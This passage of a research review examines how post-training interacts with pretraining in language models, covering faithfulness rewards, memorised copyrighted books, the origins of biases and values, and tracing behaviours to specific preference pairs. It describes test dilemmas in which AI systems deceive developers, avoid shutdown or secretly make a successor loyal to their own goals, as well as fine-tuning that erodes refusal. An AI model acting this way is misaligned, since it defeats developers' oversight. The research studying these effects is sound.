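A reward for correct answers is the same whether the model read the answer in the text or remembered it, so it may improve a model's answers without making it more faithful to the text. *GRACE* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer questions about supplied text. When only the final answer was rewarded, the model's answers improved, but the faithfulness of its reasoning steps to the text fell from 67.7 to 63.6 on one judge's scale. Adding a reward from a model that checked each step improved both answers and faithfulness. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) likewise reports that rewarding only the outcome made small reasoning models more likely to reach correct answers through unfaithful reasoning, and that rewarding individual steps helped. Both papers rely at least partly on language models as judges.

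DPO has a related weakness. It compares two responses to the same prompt, so nothing in its loss requires the supplied text to affect which response the model prefers. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measured this with

$$\mathrm{CPG}=m(x)-m(x'),$$

where $m$ is the preference margin (β times the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss), $x$ is the full prompt, and $x'$ is the prompt without the extra context. For standard DPO and two variants, most values were close to zero. These were mainly models that answer questions about images, and the researchers had removed a caption but left the image, so the caption may have told the model little that it couldn't see. Adding a term that rewards a larger difference cut one model's rate of describing objects not in the image by 36%. Ko and colleagues also report better factual accuracy in text-only tests.

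Another approach is to train the model on passages that contradict the facts, so that it has to use the passage to give the preferred answer. *Context-DPO* (2024) builds preference pairs in which the preferred response follows such a passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds data of this kind to fine-tuning to counter the inversion that Goyal and colleagues found. However, this training teaches a model to accept false passages, and the benefit may not extend to other tasks. When Goyal and colleagues added altered passages amounting to 10% of Alpaca, the model followed false biographies more often but was no better at ending sayings with the wrong word. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%.

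Training for faithfulness can also damage other parts of a model's behaviour. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, on tasks that depended on supplied text. The model became more faithful, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%, and the drop was still considerable among responses of similar length. The developers of Beam, a recent language model, reward faithfulness and instruction-following together. They pair long documents with requests for long responses, and a judge checks whether the document supports every claim and whether the response fulfils the request (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

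## Does post-training remove text memorised in pretraining or only keep it from appearing?

Models memorise exact wording as well as facts, and wording is easier to trace to a source. Many pages give the area of Lake Constance, but a model that writes out 200 consecutive words of a novel almost certainly learned them from copies of that novel. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a text if its weights store it in some form. The text is extractable if the model reproduces it word for word or nearly so. Extraction is evidence of memorisation, but a model may have memorised text that nobody can extract.

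Under a common definition, used in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (Slack and Al Moubayed, 2025), a passage is extractable if the model, given the $k$ tokens before it, reproduces it exactly when always choosing the most probable next token. The match must also be long enough to rule out coincidence, and Cooper puts the usual minimum at 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

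If a chat model never quotes a book, post-training may have erased the text or only made other responses more likely. The lack of quotations doesn't show which happened, because a small drop in each token's probability makes exact reproduction much less likely. A model that gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99 reproduces the whole passage in about 60% of samples. At 0.90 per token, it does so in only about 0.5%, although it still predicts the passage far better than a model that never saw it. Researchers therefore measure the probabilities directly, or train the model further on other texts and see whether the passage returns. If it does, its wording must have come from earlier training.

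### Copyrighted books before and after further training

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether fine-tuning makes models reproduce more text from 81 copyrighted books. They asked models to write passages from a description of their content, and measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a run of at least five consecutive words found in any of the model's responses. The ordinary chat version of GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.4%, and its longest verbatim run was 26 words. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels by Haruki Murakami. After fine-tuning, average coverage of books by 32 other authors was 48.5%, and some verbatim runs exceeded 460 words.

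Meta released both the base and instruction-tuned weights of Llama-3.1-405B, which allows a more direct test. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, with matching passages of up to 2,680 words. The instruction-tuned model's coverage was 10.5% to 24.5%, depending on the book. Fine-tuning that model on Murakami raised coverage again, to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning text was in English. Post-training seems to have overridden the base model's tendency to reproduce the books while leaving much of their text in the weights.

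To find out why fine-tuning had this effect, Liu and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data and measured how much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* the models reproduced. Models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels reproduced about as much as those fine-tuned on Murakami's, while models fine-tuned on machine-generated stories reproduced much less. Woolf's novels are out of copyright and widely available online, so the models had almost certainly seen them in pretraining. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on text from pretraining restores a model's access to what it has memorised.

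But Woolf's novels also differ from the synthetic stories in style, and Cooper points out that training on literary prose could itself make a model's wording more like a real book's. Fine-tuning on novels written after the models' training data ended would separate the two explanations. According to Cooper, the synthetic stories also raised GPT-4o's coverage, from 6.3% to 19.4%, and the Gemini and DeepSeek models trained on them produced verbatim runs of 64 and 90 words. Some memorised text therefore seems to appear even after training on stories the models had never seen.

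### How much of the coverage is memory

Cooper accepts the long verbatim runs as genuine but considers the coverage figures invalid. A five-word match is too short to rule out coincidence, since a model could write "two cups on the table" without having been trained on the book. The measure also pools matches from 100 responses to each description, so coincidences accumulate. In 24 of the 243 book-and-model combinations, coverage was between 20% and 51% although no single response reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was supposed to write.

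The descriptions may also have revealed some of the wording. They listed names and events in their original order, which a capable model could turn into a sentence that happens to match the book. Liu and colleagues excluded five-word phrases copied from the description, but this doesn't exclude words from the description that the model recombined. Cooper recommends repeating the test on books published after the models' training data ended, where any coverage would be a false positive.

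Liu and colleagues answer part of this criticism in a revised version of the paper. They compared the fine-tuned models' responses for one book with the text of an unrelated book, and found an average coverage of 11.1%. The ordinary GPT-4o's 7.4% is no higher than this, so it is not a sign of memory, while the fine-tuned models' 48.5% is well above it. However, this comparison can't measure how much text the descriptions revealed, because they didn't describe the unrelated book. The researchers also report that the overlap between a description and its passage hardly predicted the length of the longest match. This makes the descriptions an unlikely source of the long runs, but it is little evidence about the short ones.

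The revised paper also divides the covered words by the length of the run in which they appear.

| Length of run | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Multiplying the last row by average coverage suggests that runs of at least 50 words made up only about 3% of a typical book by another author, and less than 1% of one by the same author. The figures are much higher for a few famous books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of this length, and neither coincidence nor the descriptions could explain that. Post-training clearly left long passages of these books in the weights. The evidence is much weaker for most of the other books. The breakdown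 doesn't include Llama, so it is unclear how much of the text it recovered came in long runs.

Cooper adds that the basic finding isn't new. In 2025 work, Nasr and colleagues, including Cooper, recovered parts of *New York Times* articles from a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT. Cooper and others had also extracted nearly the whole first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of memorised text in leading models, so the dispute is mainly about how much this study found, and also about what the finding means for copyright. Liu and colleagues suggest that the output could substitute for the books, whereas Cooper describes most of it as scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book.

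### Traces of a single document

Banaei and colleagues' experiment on OLMo 2 1B avoids these problems by measuring probabilities. They inserted one document from each pair during mid-training and left out the other. Most of the resulting difference in log-probability remained after post-training, though it fell and rose again during it. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen inserted document scores higher than a randomly chosen left-out one, where 0.5 means that the scores don't distinguish the two groups.

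| After | Average effect per token | Share of original effect | Chance of ranking the inserted document higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 |
| SFT | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 |
| RLVR | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 |

Instruction tuning weakened the average trace, and DPO restored most of it. The model with the inserted documents and the one without them received the same preference data, so DPO is unlikely to have taught the documents again. At least part of what instruction tuning seemed to remove was probably still in the weights. DPO may instead have enlarged differences in log-probability generally, which would fit the continued decline in the last column.

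Post-training preserved most of the total trace but changed how much individual documents contributed to it. The size of the effect in each pair after mid-training correlated at 0.59 with its size after SFT, but only at 0.32 with its size after RLVR. Short posts from Stack Exchange became much harder to identify, while research papers became slightly easier.

An effect of 0.0221 per token makes a 50-token passage about three times as likely, which isn't enough to make a model quote a passage whose probability was close to zero. But the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of times a paper appeared in mid-training. After 32 insertions it was 0.7258 per token, which makes a 50-token passage about $6\times10^{15}$ times as likely. Repetition may also explain why Liu and colleagues found higher coverage for more popular books.

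Traces of a document can also fade before post-training. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in mid-training had lost at least 79% of their initial effect by the end of that stage, compared with the 11% that all of post-training removed. New traces probably fade fastest at first, so this comparison understates how much post-training would remove from equally new traces. Even so, ordinary further training can erase much of what a model has learned about a document.

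### Training against verbatim copying

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, measured how ordinary post-training affects copying, then developed a method to reduce it further. They started with Llama 3.1 8B and the versions AI2 trained from it with the Tülu 3 recipe. The web and book columns below show how often a model's continuation of a passage reproduced more than half of the original wording in order. The creative writing column shows the share of 11-word sequences in a model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile, a large open corpus. The last column shows how often the model could recite the opening of a public-domain book or poem when asked.

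| Model | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Recitation on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 33.4% | 16.0% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| After SFT | 22.1% | 1.8% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| After DPO and RLVR | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| With ParaPO added | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| With switchable ParaPO, copying off | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| With switchable ParaPO, copying on | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

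Ordinary post-training almost stopped the model from continuing book passages, but the post-trained model was slightly better than the base model at reciting famous works on request. So post-training can't have erased memorised text in general. It may have affected the two kinds of text differently, since the openings of famous works probably appear more often in pretraining data. Some of the drop in continuations may also come from the test, because a chat model may comment on a book passage instead of continuing it.

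ParaPO uses DPO to train a model to prefer paraphrases of passages it has memorised from the web. Another model wrote the paraphrases, one for each of 16,000 passages. This training reduced the base model's score for book passages from about 16% to 1.6%, although the training pairs included none of the test passages. Training on random passages instead of memorised ones reduced it only to 12.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model can learn the preference only if it has memorised one version and not the other.

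ParaPO seems mainly to suppress memorised text. It reduced copying from books it never trained against, so it can't have worked by deleting passages one at a time. By contrast, two unlearning methods that targeted the book collection brought the score for that collection to nearly zero but hardly changed copying in creative writing.

The switchable version provides stronger evidence. Its training pairs come with an instruction that either allows or forbids copying, and the preference is reversed when copying is allowed. The same weights then recited 27.5% of the famous openings in one setting and 10.5% in the other, so the missing openings must still have been available. (This version also trained on general preference data. Without it, forbidding copying sharply lowered the quality of the model's other responses.)

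Chen and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its verbatim memory and learns when not to use it. This conclusion is less certain for ordinary ParaPO. The switchable version learned to prefer the original wording in about half of its paraphrase pairs, which may have protected the memory. With ordinary ParaPO, recitation fell from 28.0% to 5.5% even though the prompts were requests for the text. Further fine-tuning on unrelated books, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, could show whether the recitation returns.

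### Memorised post-training data

Models also memorise text from post-training itself. Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples at a time and tested them after each pass over the data. The share of examples from which a model could reproduce a passage exactly rose sharply in the first few passes, often before its task performance peaked. Stopping training at peak performance therefore doesn't prevent this kind of memorisation, whereas in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment it left most unfamiliar facts unlearned. The passages were only 20 tokens long, so some matches may have been predictable phrases. The overlap in shorter phrases between a model's output and the training text usually rose before the model memorised a passage, and stopping training when this overlap crossed a threshold reduced memorisation with little loss of performance.

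Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, looked for the instruction-tuning data of OLMo 2 13B in text that the model generated. They compared each generated text with 939,000 training examples. Almost none of the texts reached a character-level similarity of 0.9, the usual threshold for approximate memorisation. Yet one generated maths problem scored only 0.70 even though it had the same question, answer and working as a training example and differed mainly in its incorrect multiple-choice options.

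The researchers therefore compared embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and the same pair scored 0.99. They estimate that character matching misses at least nine out of ten memorised examples. Exact matching has a similar weakness as a way of tracing pretraining text. Liu and colleagues searched two large web corpora for the reproduced book passages of more than 150 words, and exact search failed to find about 90% of them. When they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only 13% were still missing.

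But looser matching increases the risk of false positives, which was Cooper's objection to five-word runs. A model that has learned what school algebra problems look like could write one very close to some example among 939,000 without having memorised it. Barbero and colleagues set a strict threshold of 0.95, but they chose it by inspecting examples. Comparing the same texts with similar examples left out of training would show how many matches arise by chance. Barbero and colleagues also found that the model was more likely to memorise an example if pretraining or mid-training contained similar ones, so even a true match may depend on more than the post-training data.

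Barbero and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from a Qwen2.5 base model, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Many of these questions had become more probable than in the base model, with the probability in some cases rising from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. This happened even though reinforcement learning should cause less memorisation than instruction tuning. Instruction tuning raises the probability of every token in a given response, whereas a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information about a whole response that the model wrote itself.

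This is surprising because the reward depends on the answer, not on predicting the question. The researchers don't identify the mechanism. Training may have made questions of this kind more probable in general, just as Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on some papers also made papers they hadn't inserted more probable. Measuring the probability of similar questions outside the training set would help distinguish this from memorisation. The results also don't show how much less a model memorises in reinforcement learning than in instruction tuning, because Barbero and colleagues studied the two methods in different models with different data.

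## Do a model's biases and values come from pretraining or from post-training?

To find where a trait comes from, researchers change the base model, its pretraining data or its tuning data and see which change alters the trait. They can't search the training data for traits such as a preference for safe bets or a tendency to refuse requests, because these have no specific wording.

### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

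Early evidence suggested that biases come from the tuning data. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models for three errors that psychologists have found in people. The first is the certainty effect. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When both chances are divided by four, they tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second is belief bias, which means judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion sounds true. The third is the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse product makes a similar but better one more attractive.

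The researchers wrote treatment questions that contain the feature known to trigger the error, and control questions that don't. The bias score is the share of treatment questions on which a model picks the option the bias favours, minus the same share for control questions. A score of 1 means the strongest possible human-like bias, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction.

Tuned models usually scored higher than their base versions. The certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 for Mistral 7B and from 0.09 to 0.17 for T5, an older Google model. The belief score on valid arguments rose from 0.01 to 0.26 for Mistral and from −0.03 to 0.50 for T5. Results for the decoy effect were less consistent.

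A model that calls every argument valid gets a belief score of zero, because the argument's content doesn't affect its answer. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the base model reasoned better. Instruction tuning may only have taught the models to do the task, which would allow a bias from pretraining to show.

### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate these possibilities with a two-by-two experiment that they call cross-tuning. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each one on both models' original instruction datasets (Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5). They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12 tuned models. Models that share a dataset should have similar biases if biases come from the tuning data, while models that share a base should have similar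 biases if they come from pretraining.

OLMo and T5 suit this test because their original tuned versions had opposite biases. The tuned OLMo had a certainty score of −0.13 and a belief score on valid arguments of −0.32, while the tuned T5 had scores of 0.17 and 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo-based models still had negative scores and most T5-based models still had positive ones. The direction of the bias therefore depended mainly on the base model, even though both base models had shown little bias before tuning, with scores between −0.03 and 0.09.

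For a broader comparison, the researchers measured 32 biases, including anchoring, loss aversion and stereotyping, and treated each model's scores as a vector. They grouped the vectors by base model and then by tuning data, and measured which grouping was clearer. One of their measures was the silhouette score. If $a$ is a model's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to those in the other group, its silhouette is

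$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Found by a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

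Grouping by base model was significantly better than chance and as clear as the grouping an algorithm found from the scores alone. Grouping by tuning data was not significantly better than chance on this measure. In a comparison of about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios, grouping by tuning data was significantly better than chance, so the tuning data had some effect, but grouping by base model was still clearer (0.066 against 0.034).

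However, a silhouette of 0.104 is low, meaning that models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. The base model mattered more than the tuning data, but neither explains most of the differences between models. Some of those differences are random. Even when the researchers tuned a model on its original dataset and averaged over three seeds, its bias scores correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) or 0.59 (T5) with those of the original tuned version.

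The design may also overstate the influence of pretraining. The researchers used LoRA, which may limit how much tuning can change a model, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the effect of the base model may not be due to its pretraining data.

To address some of these concerns, Itzhak and colleagues examined public versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT. These models also grouped by base model. Architecture is a less likely explanation here because Llama-2 and Mistral are much more similar in architecture than OLMo and T5, but the researchers had no control over how the developers had tuned the models. All these base models date from early 2024 or before, and developers have since put more computing power into post-training, which could change the balance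 between pretraining and post-training.

The base model also affects the reward models used in RLHF. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings, and the resulting models still differed by family in the values they rewarded. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from their own base family, whatever preference data they trained on. RLHF could therefore give a chat model some of the biases that its reward model acquired in pretraining.

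### Pretraining on text about AI systems

Cross-tuning can't show which part of pretraining matters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes the model itself behave worse. They changed the pretraining data and kept the architecture and post-training the same.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. One model used the unfiltered text, and another used the text without documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more used the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and plot summaries. In one set of these documents, AI systems chose misaligned actions, meaning actions against their developers' intentions, such as deceiving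 them or avoiding shutdown, while in the other set AI systems faced similar choices and took the aligned action. The researchers also made versions that were trained on synthetic documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic.

Each test question describes a dilemma and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own goals. Claude Opus 4.5, a chat model from Anthropic, generated all the questions from texts on AI safety that the researchers supplied. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar texts, and the researchers based the synthetic documents on the scenarios in them. Another 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

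All the models were then trained in the same way, with instruction tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training are for a prompt that begins by telling the model it is an AI assistant. This prompt is the closest to those used for the base models.

| Pretraining data | Article questions, base | Article questions, post-trained | Textbook questions, base | Textbook questions, post-trained |
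|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 0.6% | 13.5% |

Adding documents about aligned AI throughout training lowered the base model's score on the article questions by 35.5 percentage points. After post-training, 28.6 points (81%) of that difference remained, and with other system prompts, 61% to 74% remained. The effect was also large on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers to particular scenarios.

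Documents about misaligned AI had a less predictable effect. The model that saw them throughout training was slightly worse than the unfiltered model before post-training but much better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily target bad behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. But this model's score had already fallen sharply early in mid-training, although the share of synthetic text hadn't changed, and they couldn't explain the drop. They trained each version only once, so the reversal may partly be chance. When the documents came only at the end, the model stayed worse than the unfiltered one, but post-training shrank the difference from 28.8 points to 6.5.

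Post-training therefore moved the most extreme models back towards the middle, including those that had almost always chosen the aligned action. The researchers attribute the initially aligned models' increase in misaligned choices to the safety data, which dealt mainly with harmful requests and toxic language, not with deception or the pursuit of power. More of the pretraining effect might have disappeared if post-training had covered the dilemmas in the test. The post-training recipe also left out RLVR.

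These results may also be weak evidence about a model's general character. The documents described AI systems making choices much like those in the questions, and fiction about well-behaved AI companions had much less effect. The base models differed in their scores for traits such as Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of those differences. The synthetic documents may mainly have taught the models what an AI assistant does in a certain kind of dilemma.

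### Equal refusal and unequal losses

Pretraining can also influence how well a trait survives later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from an early version of OLMo-2-1B trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each, about 1% more data. Two copies used web text, and the others used mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests with unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts.

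Every copy then received the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal. Afterwards, the safety copy refused 88.2% of harmful requests, and the copy trained on ordinary web text refused 89.5%. The two also scored similarly on tests of instruction following and general ability.

The researchers then trained both copies on either general preference data or simple arithmetic. Neither kind of training rewarded refusal, and both copies began to comply with more harmful requests. The table shows how far refusal fell, averaged over three tests. One row gives results from repeating the experiment with Pythia-1B, another small open model, whose two copies were less evenly matched at the start.

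| Further training | Loss of refusal after web text (points) | Loss of refusal after safety text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on preferences scored by AI | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| The same DPO with Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |
| DPO on human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on a number puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 |

The safety copy lost less refusal in every case. Both copies reached almost the same accuracy on each arithmetic task, so the safety copy didn't simply learn less from the further training. DPO also changed their weights by nearly the same amount.

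The difference may already have existed after instruction tuning without showing in the refusal rates, because Lu and colleagues always chose each model's most probable next token. Suppose one model gives refusal a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.60, with compliance as the only alternative, so both refuse. If further training lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1 in both models, the probabilities fall to 0.87 and 0.36, and only the first model still refuses. Measuring the probability of refusal before DPO would test this explanation.

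DPO reduced refusal less when the safety text came last. Refusal fell by about 21 points on average in a copy of the model trained on web text and then safety text, and by about 36 points in a copy trained on the same texts in the opposite order.

It is less clear which content provides the protection. The writing about AI behaviour contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the safety copy's protection probably didn't come just from training on refusals. However, the copy trained on synthetic educational text also kept much of its tendency to refuse, and after DPO its overall refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety copy's.

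The protection also shrank as the model's previous training grew. In another set of comparisons, it was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion (though this figure varied widely between runs) and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The protection seems to depend on the size of the final window relative to earlier training, since a much smaller window also had almost no effect on the early model. Mid-training can be large enough by this measure (it made up 0.7% of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's tokens), but safety text would normally be only a small part of it.

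The safety copy did not become better at recognising harm either. It also refused harmless requests more often, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' responses were. Tests of sycophancy and personality gave no stable result, so the final window seems to have affected refusal specifically rather than the model's values in general.

### Documents compared with example conversations

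In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared documents with example conversations as ways to teach a model a value. They chose concern for animals because ordinary safety training rarely covers it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, that presented animal welfare as a normal part of good decisions. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then went through ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to animals. An AI judge scored the models' answers to 26 questions about situations involving animals.

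| Ordinary examples after the animal data | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary examples. The initial advantage could also be an effect of quantity rather than format. The documents were much longer, and instruction tuning calculates the loss only on responses, so the model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the instruction-tuned model from 0.19 million.

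Another reason for caution is that the second model's score later rose by about 11 points through training unrelated to animals. The test therefore probably also measures how fully a model answers questions. The documents' advantage may have shrunk partly because ordinary tuning improved the second model's answers.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their result conflicts with *Alignment Pretraining*, where most of the effect of the aligned documents survived post-training. They suggest that the order of training may explain the conflict, because they added documents to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, while Tice and colleagues added them to base models. The amount of text may also matter. Even the *Alignment Pretraining* models that were given synthetic documents only at the end trained on about 500 million tokens of them, roughly a hundred times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh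 used. Some of the effect of the animal documents did last. In a separate test, a model trained on them also showed more concern for people than one trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after instruction tuning.

### Traits that tuning examples demonstrate

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that a model's values come from its tuning data. They tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat or Alpaca, a design similar to cross-tuning. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics that involve value judgements, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

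Here the tuning data largely determined the result. Tuning on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Tuning on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15. Qwen changed in similar ways, and WildChat also made models more neutral on the other topics. WildChat probably had this effect because its responses come from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides.

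Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation seldom changes these positions much, because the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets usually express similar values. It can change them when the paired responses express clearly different values. Some changes were large even with standard data. For example, RLHF raised support on questions about climate change by 20 points.

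The conflict with cross-tuning probably arises because the two studies measured different traits. Tuning data contains many responses showing how to handle a controversial question, and a model can copy that approach whichever base model it started from. The data contains few examples of how to choose between two gambles, so the model relies on patterns from pretraining. This suggests that tuning data determines the traits its examples demonstrate, while pretraining has more influence on other traits.

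Most of the other results fit this explanation. Choices in dilemmas about deception and power stayed close to what the base model had learned, and the post-training data hardly covered such dilemmas. Differences in personality scores mostly disappeared, perhaps because every conversation in the tuning data is written in the style of a polite assistant. Refusal depends on both stages. Instruction tuning includes direct examples of it, and Du and colleagues' experiments suggest that post-training builds or reorganises the model's internal representation of it, but late pretraining can influence how much refusal survives further training.

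Concern for animals is the exception, since ordinary examples unrelated to animals removed the documents' advantage. A model may easily lose a trait it has only recently learned from a small amount of text, even if nothing in the later data contradicts it. The cognitive biases in cross-tuning and the choices in *Alignment Pretraining* came from much longer training. To test the explanation directly, researchers could remove the tuning examples that demonstrate a trait, train again, and see whether the base model then has more influence on the trait.

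## Can a behaviour be traced to particular post-training examples?

Post-training datasets are small enough that researchers can remove examples and retrain the model. They score every example for how much it seems to contribute to a behaviour, remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain from the same starting model, and measure the behaviour again. For comparison, they also retrain with the same number of examples removed at random. If random removal reduces the behaviour just as much, the researchers haven't found its source.

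The test requires the data, the training recipe and a copy of the model from just before the stage being tested. Most of the evidence comes from AI2's Olmo models because AI2 has made all three public (AI2, 2026).

### Mislabelled preference pairs in OLMo 2

The clearest success in tracing a behaviour involves the DPO data of OLMo 2 7B, which contains 378,341 preference pairs. Before DPO, the model refused nearly all harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused most, but it sometimes complied if the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, sampled 100 responses to each of 120 such requests and found that the model complied 7.63% of the time.

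To find the pairs responsible, the researchers compared activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average hidden state at one layer while the model from before DPO reads prompt $x$ and response $y$. They collected 150 other requests that the model had refused before DPO and sometimes complied with afterwards. For each one, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful response, then averaged the differences:

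$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\big[a(x_k,y_k^{\text{after}})-a(x_k,y_k^{\text{before}})\big].$$

This vector represents the change in behaviour. Each preference pair has a similar vector, $d=a(x,y_c)-a(x,y_r)$, which represents the difference between its chosen and rejected responses. The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$\text{score}=\frac{v\cdot d}{\|v\|\,\|d\|}.$$

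A score near 1 means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the model's new responses differ from its old ones. To check $v$, the researchers added a multiple of it to the hidden states of the pre-DPO model. Compliance rose from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a format instruction but hardly changed on requests without one.

In most of the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Nobody had added these pairs deliberately. A pool of 20 language models had written the responses, and GPT-4o had graded them to choose the preferred ones. The table shows how often the model complied after the researchers removed pairs, or swapped their chosen and rejected responses, and ran DPO again.

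| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity scored by a language model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores, about 8% of the data, reduced the behaviour by 63% without hurting performance in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78%. But swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also reduced it by 35%, and both kinds of swap lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 72.5% to about 68%. Part of the reduction from swapping therefore seems to come from weakening the effects of DPO in general.

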